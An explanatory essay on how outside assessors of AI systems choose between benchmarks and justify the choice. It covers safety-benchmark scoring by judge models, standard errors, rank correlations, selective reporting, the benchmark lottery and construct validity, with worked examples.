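# How assessors choose between AI benchmarks and justify the choice

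## What an assessor uses a benchmark for, and when the choice needs a justification

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers, and people use it to compare AI systems. Each system gets the same tasks, and its scores on them combine into one number. Developers publish these numbers when they release a model, and assessors use them too. An assessor is a person or body outside the developer that tests a system and reports a conclusion that other people rely on.

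Two benchmarks with the same stated purpose can rank the same systems differently. Suppose a company asks an assessor which of two language models, A and B, is less likely to help with requests that violate someone's privacy. Several public safety benchmarks contain a privacy category. If A scores better on one and B on another, the answer depends on which benchmark the assessor ran, and the company may reasonably want to know why they chose it.

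### From a prompt to a score

The tasks in a safety benchmark are prompts, most of them requests that a model ought to refuse. The scorer gives each answer a score, and the metric combines the scores into the reported number, often the share of answers that count as correct or as unsafe. Test conditions are everything else that can change an answer, such as the wording around the task or the number of attempts. *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), a guide for outside evaluators, sorts these choices into task settings (how the model receives a task and may work on it), inference settings (how it generates its output) and scoring settings.

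A simple rule is enough to score some benchmarks. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), a paper on training models to be safe, lists a scorer for each benchmark it uses, and the one for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, picks out the letter of the model's answer. No such rule can recognise a harmful reply, so a second language model, GPT-4.1-mini, judges the responses on the paper's ten safety benchmarks. Four of those benchmarks share a judging function, with a setting that determines whether a refusal counts as right or wrong.

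Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, ran five safety benchmarks on 13 open-source models, and one type of prompt they describe asks for ways "I could" use phone calls to obtain someone's personal details. Here is how such a prompt becomes part of a score:

1. The assessor sends the prompt to model A under fixed conditions. Khan and Hadfield-Menell set the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to 0.6 and generated one reply per prompt. Suppose A replies that some callers pretend to be from a bank, adds that this is illegal, and offers no script.
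2. A judge model receives the reply with a set of instructions. Under the scorer of the benchmark HEx-PHI, it rates from 1 to 5 how far the reply complies with a request that breaks the usage policy. Suppose it gives a 3.
3. A threshold turns the rating into a label. Khan and Hadfield-Menell counted 4 and above as unsafe, so this reply counts as safe.
4. The assessor repeats this for every prompt. If 30 of 100 replies reach 4 or more, model A's unsafe rate is 0.30.

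With a different scorer the same reply could easily get the opposite label. All five benchmarks take their harm categories from the usage policies of large AI providers, but their scorers have little else in common:

| Benchmark | Judge model | Scale | Basis of the score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HarmEval | GPT-4o-mini | yes/no | The reply raises an ethical concern |
| HEx-PHI | GPT-4o-mini | 1 to 5 | Degree of compliance that violates policy |
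| JailbreakBench | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | yes/no | The reply contains specific harmful details |
| StrongREJECT | GPT-4o-mini | 0 to 1 | Non-refusal, specificity and convincingness |
| ForbiddenQuestions | ChatGLM2-6B | yes/no | The reply gives some level of answer |

An assessor who chooses a benchmark also chooses a definition of harm, whether or not the final report mentions it. For example, a reply that mentions fake bank calls but gives no script would probably pass under JailbreakBench and fail under ForbiddenQuestions. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found this kind of split on first-person prompts, where some scorers gave more weight to the user's stated intent and others to how specific the reply was.

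### Who assesses, and who relies on the result

Governments run some of the assessing bodies. The International Network that published the guide was formed in November 2024, and its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The American member body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the standards institute NIST and has evaluated frontier models (the most capable ones) with leading US developers.

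Other assessors are private: audit firms, non-profit evaluators such as METR, and testing companies such as UL Solutions, which has long tested consumer products. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for a much larger private auditing sector with access to training processes, governance records and staff. Most outside assessors today have far less access and rely on public information and the public product. Benchmarks are attractive to them because running one requires little more than the ability to send prompts to the model.

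Brundage and colleagues name users, policymakers, investors and insurers as people who rely on the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) adds business decision-makers, procurement specialists and the engineers who build models into products. According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers and regulators use capability evaluations to judge whether a system is safe to deploy, while adopters want to know whether it can take over particular tasks. Few of these readers will rerun the test, and many would be unable to.

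An assessor with no conflict of interest can still pick a poor benchmark. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) define a third party as someone external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, and they prefer third parties because these have fewer conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own metrics and criteria rather than check a company's preselected ones. This keeps the developer from picking a flattering test, but the auditor then has to justify the choice.

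Kim and colleagues also distinguish an audit, which examines what a system does, from assurance, which examines both what the system does and the process that produced it. A benchmark score is evidence about the system's behaviour, but it provides very little evidence about whether the developer's staff would notice and fix a problem, which matters for the White House accord below.

### Comparisons, thresholds and descriptions

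The claim that an assessor wants a score to support can be a comparison, such as "B helps with privacy violations less often than A". The difference between the two systems' scores then has to be larger than the benchmark's measurement error, but an error that affects both scores equally does not affect the comparison.

A threshold claim places a system above or below a set level, for example "System A helps with fewer than 20% of such requests". The score itself therefore has to be accurate, not only the ranking of systems.

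A description, such as "A can answer graduate-level science questions", states what a system can do. Supporting it requires tasks that cover that ability.

Suppose a harsh scorer adds ten percentage points to every model's unsafe rate. Model A moves from 15% to 25% and model B from 12% to 22%. B still comes out ahead, so the comparison survives. Both models have crossed the 20% line, though, and a threshold claim about either would now be wrong. (Real scorers are rarely so obliging as to be equally harsh on every model.)

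Descriptions depend more on the test conditions. The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a prompt that works badly for a particular model reveals little about what that model could do with a better one. To describe an ability, an assessor may therefore have to adapt the prompts to each model, but the scoring criteria should stay the same for all of them. A description also needs a baseline, such as the score of human experts, because readers can't otherwise tell whether a score of 10% is strong or poor.

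The privacy question is a comparison between A and B. If A helps with 30% of the requests and B with 22%, B is less likely to help, though it still helps with more than one in five. The company that asked the question may take this result to mean that B is safe to deploy, but that is a threshold claim, and the assessor would need separate grounds for it.

### Standard error

Whether 30% against 22% is a real difference depends on the number of prompts. The standard error expresses how far a score would typically move if the assessor drew a new set of prompts of the same kind. For a share $p$ measured on $n$ independent prompts it is approximately

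$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p = 0.30$ and $n = 100$, this gives a standard error of 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points. By the common convention of allowing about two standard errors on either side, model A's unsafe rate plausibly lies between 21% and 39%. Model B's rate of 22% has a standard error of 4.1 points. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{4.6^2 + 4.1^2}$, or about 6.2 points. The 8-point gap is only 1.3 times that, which is too small to tell which model has the lower unsafe rate.

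The assessor can estimate the gap somewhat more precisely because A and B answered the same prompts. Suppose A alone failed on 14 of them, B alone failed on 6, and the two behaved alike on the other 80. Counting only the prompts on which the models differed lowers the standard error of the difference to 4.4 points. The 8-point gap is then 1.8 standard errors, still short of two. With 1,000 prompts and the same rates, even the calculation that ignores the shared prompts gives a standard error of about 2 points, and the gap becomes hard to attribute to chance.

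The formula treats the prompts as a sample from a larger pool. NIST's report AI 800-3 distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed questions of one test from its accuracy on all questions of that sort. Most claims are about the larger pool rather than the particular 100 prompts. The report proposes a more elaborate statistical model for estimating the uncertainty and demonstrates it on 22 frontier language models and three benchmarks. In many cases, this method gives more precise estimates than current techniques.

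This kind of standard error doesn't account for systematic scoring mistakes. If the judge model labels every warning about phone fraud as assistance with fraud, using ten times as many prompts will shrink the error bar without correcting the mistake.

### Where the duty to justify comes from

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". These are roughly the models capable enough to do large-scale harm in the EU. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Providers therefore have to show that their evaluations meet this standard, but the article does not specify a benchmark, a scorer or a passing score.

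The International Network's guide notes that the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models requires evaluations to show internal validity (roughly, that the result reflects what the test set out to vary and not a flaw in the set-up), external validity (that the result carries over to real conditions) and reproducibility. These are useful standards of evidence, but several benchmarks might meet them and still give conflicting results.

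California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on large AI developers, also emphasizes evaluation. Khan and Hadfield-Menell object to both this law and Article 55 because, when a rule requires evaluation without specifying what counts as valid evidence, developers keep wide discretion over prompts, scorers, thresholds and what they report. They are writing about developers, but an outside assessor working under the same rules has the same discretion.

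The newest commitment is the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI), which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls it deliberately light-touch. Reuters reported in December 2026 that the six companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post).

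The auditor's task is to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which closely follows the accord's wording. The accord prescribes no tests for this. Because the auditor is assessing the company's controls, a benchmark score could support the auditor's conclusion only indirectly, for instance by revealing a dangerous ability that the company's monitoring had missed. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for their controls in place, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditor who is to check them. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

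Neither Article 55 nor the accord explicitly requires an assessor to justify the choice of a benchmark, but the obligation arises because both leave that choice open. An assessor should justify the choice when other people will act on the conclusion without repeating the test, and when another benchmark suited to the same claim might have led to a different conclusion. A developer comparing this week's version of a model with last week's for its own use doesn't need to justify the choice to anyone.

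### Rank correlation and the privacy case

How often would another benchmark have led to a different conclusion? One way to find out is to run two benchmarks on the same group of models and compare the orders. Spearman's rank correlation, written $\rho$, does this in one number. It is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For $n$ models without ties,

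$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks.

If one benchmark ranks five models 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, four models differ by one place, the squared rank differences sum to 4, and Spearman's $\rho$ is 0.8. If the second benchmark instead ranks them 3, 1, 5, 2, 4, the sum rises to 14 and $\rho$ falls to 0.3. In that case, the benchmarks disagree about which model is better in four of the ten pairs of models.

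For privacy, Khan and Hadfield-Menell found an average rank correlation of 0.290 between benchmarks, the lowest of the ten harm categories they examined. The figure is rough because it comes from 13 models and the researchers matched categories by their labels, so one benchmark's "privacy" prompts may cover different things from another's. They call the analysis exploratory for that reason. The assessor comparing A and B faces the same difficulty, since the company asked about "privacy" and each benchmark has its own version of it. On this evidence, a second benchmark with a privacy category could well reverse the answer.

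## Why a large number of benchmarks makes a choice harder to defend

An assessor who wants a second benchmark for privacy, or for almost any familiar kind of harm, has many to choose from. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) lists 195 AI safety benchmarks released between 2018 and 2026. Only seven are in its "Popular" tier, for benchmarks that the field treats as standard or cites heavily. The full number is probably higher than 195. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 for *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and stopped there because they were learning nothing new from further ones.

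Of Solanke's 195 benchmarks, 165 test models only in English, so an assessor of a Swahili chatbot has the opposite problem and may find nothing suitable. The code repositories of 137 are "stale", a word the paper doesn't define. A fixed list of prompts needs few updates, so I wouldn't

 reject a benchmark for staleness alone. It is a reason to check that the code still runs and that the judge model it calls is still available.

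### Metric collision

A long list of benchmarks is more of a problem because the scores often aren't comparable. Solanke found that scores with the same name often measure different things, and calls this metric collision. Accuracy is always the share of correct answers, but a correct answer is a short fact in SimpleQA, a reply that keeps to an explicit rule in RuLES, and the right moderation label for a prompt in GuardEval. The F1 score, which balances false alarms against missed cases, applies to single claims in one benchmark and moderation classes in another. Attack success rate usually means the share of adversarial prompts that get a harmful answer, but some benchmarks count each successful strategy only once and others grade the harm by severity.

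Readers are less likely to confuse a quiz with a moderation test because both report accuracy than to confuse two benchmarks that both report refusal rates. A high refusal rate is good on SafetyPrompts, which measures how often a model refuses harmful requests, but a high over-refusal rate is bad on OR-Bench, which measures how often it refuses safe ones. Suppose model A refuses 95% of harmful requests and 40% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 88% and 5%. A has the higher refusal rate on both benchmarks, so it does better than B on SafetyPrompts and worse on OR-Bench. A third benchmark, T3, has a "wise refusal rate" that gives credit for abstaining when the answer is uncertain. The company can therefore conclude very little from A's higher refusal rate unless the assessor also says which requests A refused.

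Safety scores have a similar problem, because different benchmarks use the name for different measures. NESSiE tests models on pairs of cases, one in which the model must withhold a piece of information and one in which it may share it. Its Safe Score covers only the withholding, so a model that refuses everything gets a perfect Safe Score, but zero on both the Helpful Score and the joint score, which requires the right behaviour in both cases. CASTLE's "safety score" averages several aspects of how safe a reply is for a particular student, and MedSafetyBench's applies medical weights. An assessor can't infer from a score of 0.9 on one of these what the model would get on the others.

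Solanke documents such cases but does not count how often they occur across the catalogue, and acknowledges that a full count would strengthen the claim. The paper also describes the reverse problem, in which one procedure produces several differently named scores. NESSiE's three scores all come from the same paired cases and keyword matching, so an assessor who reports all three has run only one test.

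### From abundance to discretion

The argument that abundance gives the assessor too much freedom has three premises:

1. Several benchmarks fit the claim.
2. They give different answers.
3. Nothing determines which one the assessor must use.

If all three hold, the assessor can pick the result by picking the benchmark.

Whether several benchmarks fit depends heavily on the claim. Several clearly fit a claim about harmful requests in English. For a narrower claim, the assessor can discard every benchmark in the wrong language or about the wrong risk, which may leave two or three of the 195, or none. The size of the catalogue is therefore a poor guide to how many benchmarks an assessor can choose from in a given case.

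The evidence that benchmarks disagree is stronger for safety than for capability. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that safety benchmarks can rank the same models quite differently, as in the privacy case. For capability, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fitted a statistical model that gives each AI system a single capability number and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. The model accounts for about 86% of the variation in scores, which would be impossible if the benchmarks had little in common. But much of that variation is between weak systems and strong ones. An assessor usually has to compare two systems of similar strength, and the unexplained 14% can easily decide which of them ranks higher.

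Convention sometimes determines the choice, although the law doesn't. According to Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*, almost all leading developers report results on capability benchmarks such as MMLU and SWE-bench Verified. A fixed rule can also determine the choice. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), which looks for faults in benchmarks, selected part of its sample by taking every benchmark that appeared in at least two of five developers' release reports. This is a sensible way to find influential benchmarks, but it would be a much worse rule for assessing the developers themselves, because they would be choosing the benchmarks they were assessed on.

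The argument also holds only if the assessor knows or can guess the results before choosing a benchmark, a premise its proponents tend to leave out. An assessor who commits to a benchmark in advance, with no idea which model it favours, can't be choosing it to make a particular model win. But readers of the assessor's report usually can't tell when the assessor made the choice.

Reporting results on only some benchmarks can hide a method's weakness, as an older example from outside language models shows. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) describes a deliberately silly method for comparing time series, which discards the first quarter of each series and measures the distance between what is left. The method clearly beat the baseline on 20 datasets that its inventors had picked for the purpose, but it was no improvement on the whole archive. Someone who saw only the 20 results could not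 have known whether the inventors picked the datasets before or after running the tests. An honest assessor who tests on one benchmark out of many has the same problem, because a cherry-picked report could look identical.

### The 20-benchmark calculation

Chance alone can supply a result worth picking. Suppose models A and B are equally good, and an assessor who would like A to win runs both on 20 independent benchmarks. On each one, the assessor tests whether the difference is significant at the usual two-sided 5% level. A test of this kind wrongly finds a difference 5% of the time, half the time in A's favour and half in B's. The chance of a significant lead for A is therefore 2.5% on any one benchmark, and the chance of at least one such lead among the 20 is

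$$1 - 0.975^{20} \approx 0.40$$

If two models are equally good and an assessor compares them on five independent benchmarks, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, the chance that at least one benchmark shows a significant lead for the model the assessor favours is about 12%. With 20 benchmarks the chance is about 40%, and it rises to 64% if the assessor doesn't care which model wins and only wants a difference to report.

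These figures assume that the assessor tests for significance. If the assessor counts any lead, and there are no ties, A scores higher on at least one of five benchmarks 97% of the time. Yu and colleagues found that safety benchmarks typically report scores without confidence intervals, so the 97% figure may be closer to ordinary practice than the 12% figure.

Benchmarks are rarely independent, however. As Khan and Hadfield-Menell ran them, three of their five used the same judge model, GPT-4o-mini. If that judge happens to like A's style of answering, all three will lean towards A together. Correlated errors of this kind reduce the chance of finding at least one lucky result, because 20 benchmarks that make similar mistakes offer fewer separate chances. If the errors follow a normal distribution and every pair of benchmarks has the same correlation, the numbers are roughly:

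| Correlation between the benchmarks' errors | Chance of at least one significant lead for A in 20 |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 21% |
| 0.8 | 11% |
| 1 | 2.5% |

The correlation here is between errors in the measured gap between A and B. It differs from the rank correlation in the privacy case, which can be high simply because some models really are much better than others.

Correlation also weakens the evidence from several significant leads. If A were no better and the 20 benchmarks were independent, A would get a significant lead on three or more only about 1.3% of the time, so three such results would be fairly good evidence that A is better. If those three benchmarks share a judge, their results may be little more informative than one.

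A standard correction for running many tests is to make the threshold stricter, here 0.25% instead of 5%. The assessor can apply it easily, but readers can do so only if they know that there were 20 tests, and they can't learn that from a report that presents one benchmark. The correction also only addresses leads that arise by chance. If A is really better at refusing fraud and B at refusing harassment, different models will lead on benchmarks with different mixtures of prompts, however many prompts the benchmarks contain, and each lead will be statistically sound.

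In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) used real data to measure how much selecting datasets can improve a method's ranking. They ran 13 forecasting methods on a collection of standard datasets and looked for the subset on which each method ranked best. With four selected datasets, about the number that most papers in the field use, 46% of the methods could rank first and 77% could rank in the top three. Using six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong winner by around 40%, but selecting which six to use could still put 77% of the methods in the top three.

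### The benchmark lottery

Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) named the idea in *The Benchmark Lottery*. They were writing about machine learning research, where a new method gets attention if it does well on the benchmarks that happen to be in fashion. They claimed that many things besides a method's quality can make it look superior, and that the choice of tasks is one of the most important.

Their best-known test used SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks whose scores combine into one. They took about 55 models and recalculated the ranking for every possible selection of tasks. The 70 ways to choose four of the eight tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different orderings of the top three.

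On the Long Range Arena, which tests models on long inputs, the model with the best overall score didn't come first on any of the five individual tasks that Dehghani and colleagues list. They also evaluated 32 image models on the 19 tasks of the VTAB benchmark, and a different model came first in each of its three task groups.

I read the SuperGLUE result as showing that the choice of tasks could decide which of several strong models won, but couldn't make a weak model win. Whichever four tasks were chosen, the winner was always one of the same six models out of 55. Many of the models were also variants of one design, so the differences between them were probably small to begin with. For an assessor comparing two close competitors, the choice of tasks is still enough to decide which one wins.

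Dehghani and colleagues use the phrase "rigging the lottery" for fields where no standard benchmark exists and researchers fit the test to the model, sometimes without realising it. Their main example is recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products. Papers in that field split the same public datasets in different ways and report different metrics, and in one case changing the metric reversed the ranking of the methods. The assessor's situation is closer to this example than to SuperGLUE, because the assessor chooses the metric and the test conditions as well as the tasks. The remedies they propose include shared guidelines for using benchmarks and proper significance tests.

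### Selective reporting by developers

Developers have a stronger motive than outside assessors to choose flattering results. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying of the company's Llama 4 models, released in 2025, that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found a related practice on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote between two anonymous answers. Some developers could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to Llama 4. This is the 20-benchmark calculation turned round, with many models on one benchmark in place of one pair of models on many. To see how much luck alone could contribute, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical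 copies of a model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. (Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, though the experiment doesn't depend on trusting their motives.)

When there are many benchmarks, it is harder to tell what a missing result means. Stanford HAI compared the results that developers had published for seven leading models. Most had reported results on the common capability benchmarks, but they had reported few on safety and responsibility benchmarks. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of these, and only GPT-5.2 had a result on StrongREJECT. The developers also run internal safety tests, so the gaps don't show that they neglected safety. But the gaps leave an assessor without a customary set of safety benchmarks to follow, which is one reason the third premise holds better for safety than for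 capability.

A missing score can also have an innocent explanation. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported scores on MMLU or the mathematics test MATH-500. The best models now do so well on both that the scores hardly distinguish them. Cost and marketing are other possible reasons, and an outsider generally can't tell which applied.

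*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* provides the best statistical evidence against widespread gaming. It compares benchmarks that at least one major developer had reported with benchmarks that none had. If developers tuned their models for the reported benchmarks or published only good results, the models should look more capable on those. They looked more capable by 0.12 units, on a scale where models gain about 0.55 units a year. But random divisions of the benchmarks produced gaps of that size fairly often, with an average p-value of 0.22, so the difference wasn't statistically significant.

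That result should lower suspicion somewhat, but the test used only 19 benchmarks, all of them for capability. It also counted a benchmark as reported once any developer had published a score on it, so it could easily miss a company that published its good scores and withheld the bad ones.

Selection can also bias a comparison while a benchmark is being built. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, imagine two models that each solve half of all tasks of some kind. A benchmark built only from tasks that the first solves and the second fails would show a huge difference between two equally able models. They argue that Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, has a milder form of this bias because its organisers kept questions that a particular group of models had failed, which puts those models at a disadvantage against any model outside that group.

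### Coverage and the slowdown after 2023

More benchmarks can cover more risks, but they give the assessor more discretion when several of them support the same claim. A benchmark for medical advice and a benchmark for phone fraud support different claims, so having both gives the assessor no extra freedom in choosing a benchmark for either.

Many existing benchmarks seem to cluster around the same kind of test. Yu and colleagues found that 170 of 210 safety benchmarks (81%) test only for risks that the designers had defined beforehand, usually with fixed prompts. Another 33 search for new forms of risks that people already expect, and only two look for unforeseen risks. Only 72 of the 210 state explicitly which risks they cover, so an assessor may have trouble finding out whether another benchmark would fill a gap.

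The other reply is that fewer new benchmarks are being released. In Solanke's catalogue, releases peaked at 57 in 2023, fell by 18% in 2024 and dropped more steeply in 2025. Solanke suggests that the field is moving from producing benchmarks to refining them. I'm not sure the counts support that conclusion, since a catalogue may take a while to include recent work, and Stanford HAI reports that benchmarking of safety and responsibility is still increasing.

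Even a real slowdown in new benchmarks would leave assessors with a growing number to choose from, because old ones stay in circulation. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Between Rigor and Reality* that the field has no established norms for retiring or revising a benchmark. They interviewed only five developers of safety benchmarks, and found that the developers often didn't know whether anyone was using their work. Those in industry said they relied on internal tests, user logs and feedback for their own safety evaluations rather than published benchmarks.

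## Validity: whether the benchmark measures what the claim says

Choosing a benchmark before seeing any results protects an assessor from the suspicion of choosing it for its results, but the benchmark may still measure the wrong thing. A benchmark's construct is the property its designers want it to measure, such as reasoning or harmfulness. Nobody can observe a construct directly, so people infer it from answers to particular tasks. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports that inference. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for tests of traits like personality.

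In the privacy case, the construct is roughly a model's tendency to help people violate someone's privacy. If most of the prompts are about financial fraud, model A's unsafe rate of 0.30 doesn't measure that tendency.

### Reliability, difficulty and popularity

A benchmark is reliable if repeating it gives nearly the same score, whether the assessor generates new replies or draws new prompts of the same kind. Validity needs some reliability, because a score that is mostly noise can't track anything. Classical test theory, the standard statistical treatment of exams, puts a limit on the correlation between a test $x$ and some other measure $y$:

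$$|r_{xy}| \le \sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}$$

Here $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are the reliabilities of the two measures, from 0 to 1. A benchmark with a reliability of 0.64 can correlate at most 0.8 with any other measure, even a perfect measure of the construct. The formula gives only an upper limit, so high reliability doesn't guarantee a high correlation. For example, if a judge model always mistakes warnings for assistance, its scores can be very reliable and still have little to do with harm.

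A test can also be hard for reasons unrelated to what it is meant to measure, so difficulty doesn't establish validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 21.1% require answers in a structured format such as JSON, which is hard for some models to produce. On these benchmarks, a model that reasons correctly but misplaces a bracket may get no credit.

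An assessor who uses a popular benchmark can compare the results with other people's, and more users have had a chance to find its faults. But popularity can also make a benchmark less valid. Bean and colleagues argue that when many developers try to raise their scores on one benchmark, the techniques that survive are the ones suited to that benchmark, so scores rise faster than the ability it is meant to measure.

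### From a concept to a score

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluating generative AI resembles measuring ideology or democracy, which social scientists have worked on for more than fifty years. They adapt a four-level scheme from political science. The background concept is everything people might mean by a term. The defined concept (their word is "systematized") is an explicit definition that names the observable things that count. The instrument is the procedure for finding and counting those things, and the fourth level is the score it produces.

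Their example is text that demeans social groups. The table's right-hand column applies the scheme to the privacy question, using an invented definition.

| Level | Demeaning text | Help with privacy violations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Background concept | All social groups, all senses of "demeaning" | Everything people call a violation of privacy |
| Defined concept | Chosen groups, such as people over 40, and listed patterns, such as equating a group with an animal | Usable steps for getting a private person's address or account details without consent |
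| Instrument | Annotators, written guidelines, a rule for adding up the counts | Prompts, judge model, scale, threshold |
| Score | Number of listed patterns in the outputs | Share of replies rated 4 or above |

An earlier paper built on the same scheme, *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024), describes validity problems as slippage between levels. In one common case, assessors ask crowdworkers whether an output is stereotyping without defining the term. Each crowdworker then applies their own definition, and nobody can tell from the score what those definitions were. Asking a judge model whether a reply is "harmful" without defining it has the same defect.

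Knowing where the error occurred helps an assessor choose the right repair. In the demeaning-text example, if the listed patterns omit common slurs, the definition is at fault, and better annotators wouldn't fix it. If the patterns are right but crowdworkers overlook ones that members of the group would catch, the instrument needs work. The choice of outputs to examine, which Wallach and colleagues treat separately, can also be at fault. An assessor who tests only English prompts, for example, can't assume the results hold for other languages.

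Separating the levels also lets more people take part. A privacy regulator may have firm views on whether publicly listed phone numbers count as private but no interest in reading a judge model's instructions. Without a written definition, such choices appear only in the instrument, where few people outside machine learning will find them.

Validity also depends on the purpose and the population, so Wallach and colleagues want people to re-examine it whenever they use an instrument in a new context. Evidence that a benchmark detects breaches of an AI provider's usage policy doesn't automatically apply to a hospital worried about patient records.

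### Broader claims need more evidence

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Measurement to Meaning*, and GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, illustrates it well. Its creators describe the problems as basic arithmetic and also as useful for probing a model's informal reasoning. Suppose model A gets 90%. An assessor could use the score to support any of these claims:

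1. A solves 90% of the questions in GSM8K.
2. A solves about 90% of new word problems of the same kind.
3. A is good at mathematical reasoning.
4. A is good at reasoning.

The first claim needs little beyond a correct scorer. The second requires that the questions represent problems of that kind and weren't in A's training data. The third covers geometry, proofs and much else that a set of short arithmetic problems leaves out, and the fourth covers law and planning too. GSM8K therefore leaves much more evidence missing for the fourth claim than for the first.

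Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school maths, but ask for more clarity when people treat the result as evidence of logical reasoning. The claim about logical reasoning is doubtful for some models, whose scores dropped significantly on a new set of similar questions written by other researchers. The drop probably occurred because the training data contained the original questions or close copies of them (contamination).

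*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives broad claims some support. It found that capability scores tend to rise and fall together, so a maths score carries information about other abilities. A system with a far higher maths score is probably the better reasoner overall, but the score isn't enough to establish what the system can do in a courtroom.

### Four kinds of evidence, applied to GSM8K

Measurement theorists distinguish many kinds of validity evidence, and Wallach and colleagues list seven. The weakest is face validity, which means that the test looks reasonable to someone. Most of the others concern how well the test covers what it is meant to measure, whether its scores relate to some outside criterion, whether they agree with scores on other tests, and the consequences of using it.

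Content coverage is the extent to which the tasks represent every important part of the construct. If the construct is grade-school word problems, GSM8K covers it fairly well, because annotators wrote the questions from a varied set of starting prompts and other people checked them. But it has no reworded versions of the same question, which matters because language models are sensitive to wording. Bean and colleagues describe a less obvious gap in AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's AIME score wouldn't predict how well it handles large numbers.

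An outside criterion is a result that people care about for its own sake. A school that wants a homework tutor could have teachers mark several models' work on this term's exercises and check whether the models with higher GSM8K scores also got better marks. Comparing scores with an outside criterion often gives the most persuasive evidence, but it is also often the most expensive to collect. For a safety benchmark, this evidence may be impossible to get, because the natural criterion is harm to real people, which an assessor can't set up as a test and may never hear about.

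GSM8K should rank models much as other tests of word problems do (convergent validity), and its ranking should agree less with those from tests of other skills (discriminant validity). People tend to forget discriminant validity. GSM8K's creators say that part of the difficulty is reading comprehension. If its ranking matched that of a reading test as closely as that of another maths test, a low score could mean that a model misreads the questions. Khan and Hadfield-Menell tested both kinds of validity on the harm categories of safety benchmarks.

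Evidence about consequences concerns what happens when people act on the score. GSM8K's scorer checks only the final answer, so a school that bought the top-scoring model as a tutor might get correct answers with explanations that children can't follow. Developers competing on GSM8K would have no reason to improve those explanations. Some measurement theorists object that consequences are a matter of policy, not validity, just as a thermometer is accurate whatever people do with the reading. The objection seems right for harm that comes from misuse. But the school's problem arises because the score leaves out the quality of the explanations, and an assessor who knows the school is choosing a tutor can notice this in advance.

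### The review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues examined how often benchmark creators provide such evidence. They started with 46,114 papers from leading machine learning and language processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189. A language model, GPT-4o mini, screened out most of those, and 29 expert reviewers read the remainder and kept 445. The reviewers answered 21 questions about each benchmark, covering its definition, tasks, scoring and claims.

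In 78.2% of the papers, the creators defined what they were measuring. The reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested, which leaves about 41% of all benchmarks with a definition the field broadly accepts. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In 12.3% of cases, the creators took their questions entirely from easily available data, and in another 27.0% they did so in part. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

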